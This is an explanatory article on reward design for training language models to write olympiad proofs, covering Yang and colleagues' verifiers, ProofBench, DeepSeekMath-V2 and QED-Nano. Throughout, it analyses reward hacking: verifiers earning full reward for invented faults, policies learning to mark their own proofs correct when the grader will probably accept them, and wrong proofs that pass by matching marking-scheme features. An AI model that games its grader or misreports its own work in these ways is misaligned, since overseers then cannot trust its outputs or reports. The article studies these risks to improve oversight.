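Yang and colleagues rewarded a verifier when its verdict matched the label, regardless of the reasons it wrote beforehand, and those reasons degenerated. Early in training the verifiers tended to accept proofs, and accepting a proof takes fewer words than explaining a fault. The usual GRPO weighting gives each response the same total influence whatever its length, so each token in a short, correct acceptance counted for more, and the reasons shrank to almost nothing. DAPO's weighting gives longer responses more influence, and it produced long, repetitive reasons instead. Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two and added another language model that cancelled the reward for garbled or looping text.

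Training raised the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8%, and the largest verifier's from 72.5% to 82.4%. On ProofBench, the largest verifier's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 69.4%. Using a variety of methods to produce the training proofs seems to have helped, because without that variety accuracy fell to 69.9%, below the untrained model's. That run had only a third of the data, but a run with proofs from fewer models had little more data and still reached 74.1%.

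The same study tested OPC-R1-8B, a verifier that another team had trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. It scored 82.0% on the benchmark built alongside its training data but 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test, lower than the starting model scored without that training. Training on a narrow set of examples can evidently teach a verifier habits that don't work on other proofs, even if every label is right.

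### Training a grader on the policy's own attempts

Aggarwal and colleagues took the opposite approach with their RLLM method. They trained the verifier on attempts by the same policy it would later grade, so the training covered the mistakes it would encounter. The verifier slightly outperformed a prompted judge on final answers, but its benefit for proofs remains unknown.

The approach is also limited because the verifier learns from attempts collected before further training changes the policy. The policy's later proofs may contain mistakes that were rare or absent in those attempts. A verifier trained on broader data should handle this change better, though that data may cover the policy's current mistakes less closely. A developer could use both kinds of data by starting with varied proofs and adding new attempts from the policy as training proceeds.

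### Style, length and the author model

Ideally a grader's mark would depend only on the mathematics. Yang and colleagues tested this by preparing versions of their test proofs in the styles of a maths forum, a textbook and a research article. Their verifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 58.2% on the forum versions, 68.5% on the textbook ones and 67.5% on the research ones. They call it robust because it still beat the untrained model on all three.

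If the rewriting left each proof's correctness unchanged, then style alone altered many verdicts, but it is hard to guarantee that rewriting preserves correctness. When DeepSeek-R1 rephrased official USAMO solutions for the training set, 78 of the 208 results were labeled "incorrect". Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrongly accepted proofs from wrongly rejected ones, so the forum style may have made the verifier stricter, more lenient or erratic.

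Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had graded badly wrong. Some had earned high marks because their sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even though their central claim was false. They also read the 20 proofs on which o3's marks changed most when it graded without both documents. Of these, 80% were polished but contained a basic logical error. One, a Putnam proof, earned 1 point with the documents and 7 without them. This suggests that polish may have raised o3's marks, but language models polish most of what they write, and the 80% figure means little unless we know how common polish was among the proofs that o3 marked correctly.

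The evidence on whether graders favour their own model's proofs is somewhat better, because it compares each mark with an expert's. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and didn't over-mark o3's. R1's proofs were the weakest of the three sets and left the most room for over-marking, so differences in quality don't explain why Gemini over-marked its own proofs more than R1's. R1 over-marked its own proofs by 0.99, but it over-marked Gemini's by almost as much (0.96). The o3 grader was slightly harsh on its own proofs. A grader may therefore favour its own model's proofs, but not every grader does.

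ProofBench can't be used to determine whether length itself affects grades, because it leaves the models' proofs unedited and a longer proof may contain more mathematics. Researchers could test this directly by padding or trimming a proof without changing its argument, having an expert confirm that only the length had changed, and grading both versions.

### Why agreement isn't enough for training

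Accuracy on a test set averages over right and wrong proofs, but the harmful mistakes in training are the wrong proofs that a grader accepts. Yang and colleagues report how often their smallest verifier rejected each of three kinds of wrong proof. Weighted by how common each kind was, these rates imply that it accepted about 43% of wrong proofs, which is its false-positive rate. Its overall accuracy of 76.8% implies that it accepted about 90% of correct ones.

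Suppose a policy gets a hard problem right one time in twenty, and the verifier has the same error rates on the policy's proofs as on the test set. Correct proofs that pass would make up 4.5% of all attempts ($0.05 \times 0.90$), and wrong proofs that pass would make up about 41% ($0.95 \times 0.43$), so roughly nine in ten of the rewarded proofs would be wrong.

Training might still work at first, because a correct proof is twice as likely to pass as a wrong one. But the wrong proofs that pass may share some easily learned feature, such as headings that match the marking scheme. As more of the policy's wrong proofs acquire this feature, the verifier's false-positive rate on the policy's proofs rises. Its score on the test set stays the same, because those proofs haven't changed.

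Finer marks don't remove the problem. ProofGrader's marks are off by nearly a full point on average, and GRPO would turn an error of that size into a large advantage whenever all the proofs in a group deserved the same mark. ProofGrader's bias is almost zero, but it gives at least two points too many to 10.8% of proofs and at least two too few to 12.2%. These mistakes don't cancel in training, because the policy moves towards the proofs marked too high and away from those marked too low.

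Marks that are too low can also shape how a policy writes. ProofGrader sometimes penalised a proof for a false start even though a valid argument followed, and sometimes for leaving trivial steps unjustified. Training against ProofGrader would plausibly teach a policy to hide its false starts and justify every step at length.

Choosing the best of 16 proofs is a mild form of the same pressure. ProofGrader's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but some methods that compare proofs in pairs began to choose worse ones. Training repeats the selection over hundreds of steps and changes the candidates each time. Ma and colleagues had not trained a policy against ProofGrader when they published, but they report that another team has since used its marking-scheme method as the reward for a small model, QED-Nano. Developers who train against a grader can have experts periodically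 mark a sample of the policy's highest-scoring proofs, because the proofs that the grader overrates will collect there.

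## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained verifier and a required self-evaluation

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the reward and the prompts behind its olympiad proof model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes a natural-language proof, assesses it and gives it a mark, all in one response. A trained verifier scores both the proof and the assessment. The model's weights are also public. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, reports that the model has 685 billion parameters and an open Apache 2 licence. Because the prompts and the reward formula are available, readers can trace several features of the model's writing to the rule that caused them.

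### Training the first verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. It gave priority to olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A variant of an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Left alone it tended to write short proofs with errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then marked a random sample on a three-level scale:

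- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads the problem, the proof and these general criteria. It gets no reference solution and no marking scheme for the particular problem, although marking schemes reduced the error of every grader that Ma and colleagues tested on ProofBench. DeepSeek withheld both because it wants a verifier that can work on open problems, which have no known solution.

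For each proof, the verifier writes an analysis and ends with a mark $s'$. If the experts' mark is $s$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof gets a reward of 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a worthless proof gets 0. The format term is 1 if the response contains the phrase "Here is my evaluation of the solution:" and a boxed mark after a second fixed phrase, and 0 otherwise. The two terms are multiplied, so an accurate mark in the wrong format gets 0.

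### Correct marks with invented faults

This reward doesn't depend on the content of the analysis. Suppose a proof relies on a false lemma and the experts gave it 0. If the verifier misses the false lemma, wrongly reports that the proof omits a base case, and scores the proof 0, it still receives the full reward of 1. Invented faults go unpenalized only in flawed proofs, because a verifier that invents a fault in a correct proof will normally also score it too low.

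A similar reward degraded the written reasons that Yang and colleagues' verifiers gave. Bad reasons matter more in DeepSeek's system because the policy uses the verifier's analyses to revise its proofs, so an invented fault could lead the policy to rewrite a sound step.

DeepSeek's remedy was a *meta-verifier*, a grader that checks whether the faults in an analysis are real. Experts marked the quality of the first verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict those marks. Its prompt tells it to give 0 if every reported fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, it can still give 0.5 because the analysis is badly expressed or its mark doesn't match the faults. DeepSeek then continued training the verifier with this score as a third factor:

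$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The complaint about the missing base case now earns nothing, because $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. But those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's own mistakes. Shao and colleagues don't report expert scores for the new analyses, or how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

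The meta-verifier also doesn't penalise the verifier for missing errors. Its instructions are to ignore anything favourable that an analysis says about a proof, and to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors. Missing an error therefore lowers the verifier's reward only through $R_{\text{score}}$, and only if it changes the mark. A verifier can earn the full reward after finding one of three fatal errors, but may lose half of it for listing all three and describing one wrongly. Training would plausibly favour short lists of faults that the verifier is unlikely to describe wrongly, although the paper doesn't give the number of faults per analysis.

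DeepSeek went on to train a single model for both tasks, so the same verifier can assess a proof and check an assessment.

### The reward for the proof and the self-evaluation

When DeepSeek asked its proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws in it. The developers therefore made the self-evaluation part of the reward:

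$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ rates the self-evaluation, and is high if the policy gives its proof the same score as the verifier and the faults it reports are real. The table shows the maximum reward for a response, assuming the right format and a full score from the meta-verifier.

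| Verifier's mark for the proof | Policy marks itself 1 | Policy marks itself 0.5 | Policy marks itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A half-right proof earns $0.76 \times 0.5 = 0.38$ for the proof itself. An accurate self-evaluation adds at most 0.24, for a total of up to 0.62. If the self-evaluation gives the proof full marks instead, $R_{\text{score}}$ falls to 0.5 and the total is at most 0.50. A wrong proof earns nothing if the self-evaluation marks it as right, and up to 0.24 if the self-evaluation marks it as wrong. To earn the 0.24, the self-evaluation has to identify a real fault, since a vague or invented one would fail the meta-verifier's check. If the output doesn't follow the prescribed format, every entry in the table becomes 0.

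The policy also loses reward for underrating its own proof. If it reports an imaginary fault in a correct proof, it gets 0.76 instead of 1. (The 0.88 in the table is hard to reach, because a faultless proof has no real fault to report.) The weights ensure that a worse proof never earns more than a better one, whatever the self-evaluations. A proof that the verifier marks 1 earns at least 0.76, one marked 0.5 earns between 0.38 and 0.62, and one marked 0 earns at most 0.24.

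The self-evaluation nevertheless has a large effect on hard problems, where every attempt in a GRPO group may fail. If the policy writes four wrong proofs and admits the faults in two of them, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, as it did with the bonus for headings. If one of the four proofs is right and the policy says so, admitting a fault in another only reduces the penalty for that faulty proof. Shao and colleagues say they used GRPO but not whether they kept the division. Without it, the advantages for the four wrong proofs would be only ±0.12.

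This reward could lead to behavior like OpenAI's blank answer to problem 6, since a policy that can't solve a problem earns more reward by admitting it. But DeepSeek's policy still has to present its best attempt alongside the admission.

### When a false claim still pays

The reward compares the policy's mark with the verifier's, which may itself be wrong. Suppose that the verifier will give a certain proof 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the policy marks itself 1 and reports no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to object to, and the self-evaluation earns $0.24p$ on average. If the policy marks itself 0, it earns $0.24(1-p)m$, where $m$ is the chance that the faults it names pass the meta-verifier's check. Claiming to be right therefore pays better than admitting failure when

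$$p > \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

If the meta-verifier accepts every admission, the threshold is 50%. If it accepts four in five, the threshold drops to about 44%, because only admissions, not claims of success, can fail its check.

So this reward teaches the policy to give itself a 1 when its proof will probably pass. That is a lower standard than the prompt's, which allows a 1 only if the policy can't find any issue. The calculation also shows that if the verifier accepts some type of wrong proof more than half the time, training will favour writing such proofs and scoring them 1. Yang and colleagues' smallest verifier accepted about 43% of wrong proofs overall, so it may well have accepted more than half of some types. DeepSeek's verifier is far larger and probably better, but DeepSeek hasn't published how often it accepts wrong proofs.

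### What the prompts demand of the text

The generation prompt includes the full grading criteria that the verifier will apply to the policy's output. Shao and colleagues wanted the model to earn its reward through deliberate reasoning instead of blind trial and error. They wrote in the prompt that the worst possible response is a wrong solution falsely claimed to be correct, and they added a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The table lists the features requested in the prompt and what encourages each one in training.

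| Feature of the output | What encourages it |
|---|---|
| The headings "Solution" and "Self Evaluation" | Format reward |
| One fixed phrase to open the evaluation and another before the mark | Format reward |
| A boxed mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 | Format reward, and $R_{\text{score}}$ for the right value |
| "Comprehensive and easy-to-follow" prose | The verifier's criteria, which reserve 1 for clearly demonstrated steps |
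| A proof of every result taken from a paper | The verifier's criteria, which rule out a 1 otherwise |
| An account of the steps that the policy doubted | The prompt, with a check on the faults it reports |

The headings, phrases and box have a certain cause, because a response that departs from the format earns nothing.

Training with this reward would plausibly make proofs longer and more explicit. A proof that omits details can get 0.5 from the verifier, which lowers its maximum reward from 1 to 0.62. The reward formula has no length penalty, so it favors including a step when it's unclear whether the step is needed. But the paper doesn't compare the length or style of proofs before and after training.

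Similarly, the citation rule requires a solution that relies on a result from a paper to prove that result. This would discourage the vague appeals to standard results that Alex Meiburg complained about. Taken literally, the rule would also make research proofs extremely long, since mathematicians routinely build on theorems without reproving them. The prompt doesn't specify which standard theorems an olympiad solution may use without proof.

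The self-evaluation instructions require the policy to explain, for each doubtful step that turns out to be correct, why it doubted the step and why the step is right. This gives the policy an incentive to describe doubts whether or not anything in its working corresponds to them, so such a passage is not good evidence that the policy was ever unsure.

It is unclear whether this verifier would score a smooth proof higher than a clipped one like OpenAI's. The criteria include clear steps, but a terse calculation can be clear to a language model. Researchers with enough hardware could test this by having the final model grade a smooth and a clipped version of the same proof, since its weights are public and it can act as the verifier.

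### Automatic labels in the last two rounds

DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of training. In each round it improved the verifier first, then started the proof generator from the verifier's parameters and trained it to write proofs. Better proofs contain subtler errors, so the verifier needed new labelled examples in every round. At first experts supplied the labels, with several of the verifier's analyses beside them to point out possible faults. The researchers then automated the process:

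1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier gives $m$ verdicts. The analysis counts as valid if most of these confirm its findings.
3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest mark. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof receives that mark. If none of the $n$ analyses found a real fault, the proof receives 1. In any other case the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

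The paper doesn't give values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, but an example with 16 analyses and a requirement of two valid ones shows why the method can work. Assume that each analysis has a 20% chance of catching a fatal error in the proof, and that the meta-verifier always recognises a real fault and rejects an invented one. At least two analyses will catch the error about 86% of the time, and the proof will get the right label. Exactly one will catch it 11% of the time, and the proof will go to an expert or be dropped. All 16 will miss it only 3% of the time, and the proof will get a 1, whereas a single analysis would miss it 80% of the time.

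The calculation assumes that every analysis has the same modest chance of success, but the verifier may never detect some kinds of error, however many analyses it runs. A proof with such an error gets a 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label to accept the error. The proof generator begins each round with the verifier's parameters, so it may well miss the error too and keep making it. Experts could correct these labels, but the automatic process replaced them entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

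### Who marked the results

DeepSeek's own verifier marked some of the published results, and human experts marked others.

| Test | Result | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt at a time | Higher marks than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024, up to eight successive attempts | Marks rose as the number of attempts grew | DeepSeek's verifier |
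| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |

The comparison on the in-house problems favours DeepSeek's model, because its training rewarded high scores from earlier versions of the verifier that graded the comparison, and the competing models' training did not. Its proofs may be better, but the test can't distinguish better mathematics from a better fit to the verifier.

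In the test on the shortlisted problems, the model revised its proof until it gave itself a perfect mark or ran out of attempts. The researchers ran 32 such sequences per problem. The proofs the model marked highest also scored well above average with the verifier. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. The result supports the narrower claim that the model can predict the verifier's marks, which $R_{\text{score}}$ trained it to do.

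The expert-marked contest results are better evidence, though they come from a search that used a lot of compute. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It kept the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults. It then wrote a revised proof from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks, and experts marked the highest-scoring proof. The model scored 118 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90, but a single response from the model would presumably score lower.

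A search like this also tests the verifier. The experts gave its best proofs full marks on 20 of the 24 contest problems. If wrong proofs that pass all 64 checks were easy to find, the search would often have found them, and the experts would have rejected more of its best proofs. Shao and colleagues say that on the unsolved problems the model "typically" identified the real faults in its own proofs. They don't report how often it failed to do so, though those cases would have been the most informative.

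DeepSeek arranged the expert marking itself, whereas IMO coordinators marked Gemini Deep Think's solutions in 2025. Different people also marked the two models on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind that is separate from Ma and colleagues' ProofBench. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives 65.7% for Gemini Deep Think on the advanced half, about four points above DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's experts marked its model by the benchmark's guidelines, while the other scores came from the benchmark's creators, and two teams of markers could easily differ by four points.

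None of these tests isolates the effect of the self-evaluation reward, because the paper doesn't include a comparison model trained with $R_Y$ alone. The self-evaluation reward, weighted at 0.24, may have improved the proofs, or it may only have made the model report the flaws in bad proofs more accurately.

### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek soon used the method again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, trained with the DeepSeekMath-V2 problems and reward, other reasoning tasks, and a reduced length penalty. At test time the model revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect mark or reached a limit on revisions. The paper reports 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 102 of 126 on the China Mathematical Olympiad 2025, but its account of the evaluation doesn't identify the markers. The scores suggest that the method works in a model trained for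 more than proofs, but they aren't an independent replication because they come from the same company. Outside DeepSeek, the small proof model QED-Nano learned partly from DeepSeekMath-V2's outputs.

In tests with software tools, the main DeepSeek-V3.2 model often checked its own work redundantly, sometimes until it filled its context window. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper mentions the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward only in connection with Speciale, so although this habit looks like a side effect of rewarding self-evaluation, other parts of the training could have produced it.

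*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses self-verification as a filter. For its most compute-intensive mathematics test, the model wrote natural-language solutions and discarded those that failed its own checks. A second stage used the remaining solutions as guides for writing formal proofs in Lean. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the Putnam 2025 problems, and an answer counted only if a strict mechanical checker accepted the formal proof. Errors in the model's self-checks could therefore waste computation but couldn't raise the score. The paper doesn't report the same test without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

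DeepSeek extended the idea well beyond mathematics in the same model. For tasks that are hard to verify, it stopped using scalar reward models and had the policy grade responses against rubrics, training its writing and judging together. The paper claims that this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human labels, but it doesn't report the grader's accuracy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often document such practices only in part. When one set of parameters does both jobs at once, a change that makes the policy write in a certain way may also make it score that way of writing more highly. DeepSeekMath-V2 reduced this risk by training its verifier and its proof generator in turn. DeepSeek could check for the problem here by having an earlier version of the grader, or human experts, score the same responses.

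## QED-Nano: marking schemes as the reward for a small model

In April 2026 a team from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina published *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which describes how they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs in natural language. The model is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeekMath-V2, and the team released it with its data and code. During training, an existing open model grades each proof against a marking scheme written for that problem. FriendliAI, which hosts the trained model, says training took four days, or 9,216 H100 chip-hours.

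### A marking scheme for every problem

The team collected about 5,000 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving and from competitions with official solutions. They removed routine exercises, problems with images and all problems from 2025 competitions, which they wanted to keep for testing. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, using the ProofBench method. Ma and colleagues had experts check the ProofBench schemes, but Qu and colleagues don't describe checking theirs.

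One problem fixes a positive integer $c$ and defines a sequence by $a_1 = 1$ and $a_{n+1} = d(a_n) + c$, where $d(m)$ is the number of divisors of $m$. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle. A short proof uses the bound $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$, which holds because every divisor of $m$ except $m$ itself is at most $m/2$. If $a_n \le 2c+2$, then $a_{n+1} \le (c+1) + 1 + c = 2c+2$, so no term exceeds $2c+2$. The sequence therefore has finitely many possible values and must repeat one. Each term determines the next, so the sequence cycles from then on.

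| Part of the scheme | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | State or prove a bound such as $d(m) \le m/2 + 1$ | 1 point |
| Checkpoint | Use it to bound each term by the one before | 2 points |
| Checkpoint | Conclude that the whole sequence is bounded | 2 points |
| Checkpoint | Infer by the pigeonhole principle that some value repeats | 1 point |
| Checkpoint | Conclude that the sequence cycles, since each term determines the next | 1 point |
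| Zero-credit item | Call the sequence periodic because it is bounded, without proving that it is bounded | No points |
| Deduction | Prove boundedness but never mention the pigeonhole principle or the finite number of values | Cap at 5 |
| Deduction | Rely on $d(n) \le \sqrt{n}$ for small $n$, where it is false | Minus 1 |

The cap is a written rule that directly rewards explicit prose. An experienced mathematician might go straight from "bounded" to "periodic" and trust the reader to supply the missing sentence, but under this scheme the proof loses two points for the omission. Standard GRPO would turn those two points into full-sized advantages in a group whose proofs differ only in that sentence.

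The first checkpoint is easier to earn because it gives a point for stating the bound without proving it. Ma and colleagues' experts complained about this kind of credit in ProofBench. If 4 of 16 failed attempts state the bound and earn 1 point, while the other 12 earn nothing, the advantages are about +1.73 for the 4 and −0.58 for the 12. The policy then learns to state the bound whether or not it can use it.

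The team tested two versions of the grading instructions from Ma and colleagues' work. One tells the grader to treat the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and to credit any valid method. The other, which the team calls strict, requires the grader to follow the scheme. Qu and colleagues say the strict version rejects solutions that deviate from the scheme, but it also tells the grader to match the steps of a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints. It is less consistent than the advisory version, because it also tells the grader to "auto-penalize" an omitted step and drops the rule against penalising a different order or different lemmas. The strict version did better in the team's tests, and a proof by an unexpected method can still earn full marks under it, though following the expected route is presumably safer.

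OpenEnv's *QED Math Environment*, a port of the training environment, removes the policy's working before grading and divides the mark by 7 to get the reward. It also has options to penalize length and to turn every mark from 1 to 5 into a 1, which would remove most of the partial credit. Both are off by default, but the original run may have used different settings.

### Choosing a grader for speed

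At each training step the policy wrote 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, so the grader had 1,024 proofs to mark. A slow grader would have delayed both new proofs and updates to the policy. The team therefore wanted the fastest grader that was accurate enough.

QED-Nano measured the grader's accuracy relative to each problem's mean mark, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and a grader that gives every proof one point too many therefore does no harm. For each problem, it subtracted the grader's mean mark from the grader's marks, did the same with the reference marks, and averaged the absolute differences between the two sets. Suppose the reference marks for four proofs are 7, 3, 1 and 1, and the grader gives 7, 5, 3 and 1. After subtracting the means, the reference marks are +4, 0, −2 and −2, and the grader's are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Each of these adjusted marks differs from its reference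 by 1, so the error is 1.

The first test used 438 human-marked solutions from MathArena, a competition benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, had an error of 1.21 with the strict instructions and 1.43 with the advisory ones. The least accurate of the five prompts had an error of 1.57. It included a warning that language models often bluff and an instruction to penalize any skipped step.

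For the second test, the base model and a larger Qwen model wrote solutions to 60 of the training problems. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 with medium reasoning and 1.17 with high reasoning, while the 120-billion-parameter version had an error of 1.16. Including a reference solution made all three slightly less accurate, so the team left it out. The differences were small enough that it was reasonable to choose the smaller model at medium reasoning for its speed.

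However, the reference marks in the second test came from Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the schemes and later judged the finished model's proofs. If Gemini consistently gives too much credit for an easy first step, that mistake enters the reward through the schemes, and neither the second test nor the final evaluation would reveal it. The test proofs also came from models that hadn't yet trained against this grader, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the grader remained once the policy adapted to it.

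The finished policy became better at proofs than its grader, GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 44.9% on ProofBench compared with the grader's 38.4%. This is possible because the marking scheme already lists the steps a proof needs, and checking for them is easier than finding them.

### Imitation and the length explosion

The policy started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. Before any reinforcement learning, the team trained it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's responses token by token, with no grader involved. They first collected 7,500 responses, including wrong proofs, but training on one correct solution for each of 4,300 problems gave better results, so they started reinforcement learning from that model.

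Training the model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's responses caused what Qu and colleagues call a length explosion. None of the examples exceeded 45,000 tokens, but the trained model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was failing. It repeated itself or wandered until it reached its length limit. Qu and colleagues say it had copied the superficial form of long proofs without learning the reasoning. A plausible reason it didn't stop is that DeepSeekMath-V2's responses end once it has a proof to present, and a much smaller model that never finds a proof may never write the kind of passage that ended the examples.

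When reinforcement learning then began with a limit of about 50,000 tokens, around 60% of attempts ran over it. Those attempts presumably earned nothing, because they were cut off before there was a finished proof to mark. On average, only six or seven of the 16 attempts in a group would have finished, so much of the reward signal would have reflected whether an attempt finished. Qu and colleagues say the overflow made it harder to credit good reasoning. The outputs became shorter as training went on.

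When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, without the imitation stage, its outputs became longer. About 95% of that model's responses had fitted within the token limit from the start. The marking schemes evidently don't consistently favour either short or long outputs. The token limit is the most likely cause of the shortening. It worked like a format reward, because unfinished proofs earned no marks. Qu and colleagues describe no separate penalty for length.

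A method called the reasoning cache, described in *Reasoning Cache* (2026), sped up the shortening. It replaces one long output with several rounds. In each round the model works on the problem, then a summary replaces the working, and the next round starts from the problem and the summary. QED-Nano trained with three rounds, each short enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. Even so, the finished model averaged about 94,000 tokens per problem on IMO-ProofBench when it answered in a single round. Most of that must be working, because the proof the team prints from the standalone model is a page or two long.

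### Scores at each stage

The table gives scores in percent. Gemini 3 Pro marked the two proof benchmarks, and those scores are averages of three runs. IMO-AnswerBench checks only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
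| With a scaffold at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

Imitation nearly doubled the score on IMO-ProofBench, and reinforcement learning added only half a point, less than the variation between runs. On ProofBench, reinforcement learning added 11.6 points. Qu and colleagues don't explain the difference. ProofBench's marking schemes were produced by the same method as the training schemes, so a policy that had learned to earn points under such schemes would gain more on ProofBench. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the score for final answers, which doesn't depend on a marking scheme, also rose by 10 points.

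Another possibility is that the model had already learned from imitation what it would have learned from reinforcement learning about the IMO-ProofBench problems. Reinforcement learning did raise the score on that benchmark when the team applied it to the original Qwen model. If this explanation is right, the gains from the two stages overlapped on IMO-ProofBench but added up on the other benchmark, and it remains unclear why the benchmarks would differ.

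The last row uses a *scaffold*, a program that calls the model many times on one problem. The model writes several solutions, then writes new ones after reading random selections of the old ones. A language model picks the final solution in a knockout tournament. This takes about 22 times as many tokens as a single answer and brings the model within about a point of DeepSeekMath-V2's 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench. The gain comes from the search and may be hard to train into the model. In experiments on competition mathematics, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) found that a model trained on transcripts of its own scaffold couldn't match the scaffold's accuracy, though a larger model could.

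The team also tried DeepSeekMath-V2's scaffold, whose prompts demand rigorous proofs. It raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench to 54.0%, but lowered its final-answer score from 66.3% to 58.3%. The scaffold rejected solutions that reached the right answer but skipped details, and the replacements, which looked more rigorous, were sometimes wrong. The scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's final-answer score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect of demanding rigour depends on the model.

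### One evaluator reads the proofs

A team member with long experience of judging model-written proofs compared QED-Nano's solutions with and without DeepSeek's scaffold on 14 problems, including all six from the 2025 IMO. For five of the problems, the evaluator also assessed the original Qwen model and Nomos-1, a 30-billion-parameter proof model from Nous Research. Nomos-1's weights are public, but its developers haven't published a detailed training recipe.

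One problem is to find every function $f$ on the integers with $f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x+y))$. Setting $x = 0$ and, separately, $y = 0$ gives two identities, which combine into $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y) - f(0)$. So $f$ must have the form $f(x) = kx + c$, and substituting this into the equation leaves only $f(x) = 0$ and $f(x) = 2x + c$.

- Qwen found the two identities, tried linear functions and then claimed without a proper proof that there were no others. It had the right answer and got 1 out of 7.
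- QED-Nano gave the full derivation in eight numbered sections and expanded every line of algebra. The evaluator thought this slightly excessive but easy to check, and gave it 7.
- Nomos-1 gave much the same argument more compactly, and also got 7.

The evaluator described QED-Nano's proofs as generally well structured, explicit and easy to follow, with a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. The scaffold mainly fixed mistakes and did not change the proofs' style. Nomos-1's proofs were concise and sometimes elegant, but the evaluator warned that this style makes mistakes harder to detect. A phrase like "A direct computation gives" is acceptable from an expert, but a reader who doesn't trust the writer has to do the computation.

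That warning is sensible, but it rests on very few proofs. Nomos-1 produced a readable proof for only three of its five problems, and on the other two it looped until it had used up its 260,000 tokens. All three readable proofs received full marks. The evaluator found one of the concise proofs slow to verify, which supports the claim that brevity makes proofs slower to check, but the evaluation gives no example of brevity hiding a serious error.

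QED-Nano with DeepSeek's scaffold made the worst hidden errors in a long calculation for problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a geometry problem. Gemini 3 Pro gave the solution a 7, and the evaluator gave it a 0. The solution uses $D$ first for a point and then for the constant $\gamma^2 + \Delta^2$, and later treats $D^2$ as equal to the same constant. It also contains an incorrect formula and skips major steps by calling a simplification "straightforward (though lengthy)". Without the scaffold, QED-Nano's solution to this problem had only minor slips and got a 6 from the evaluator.

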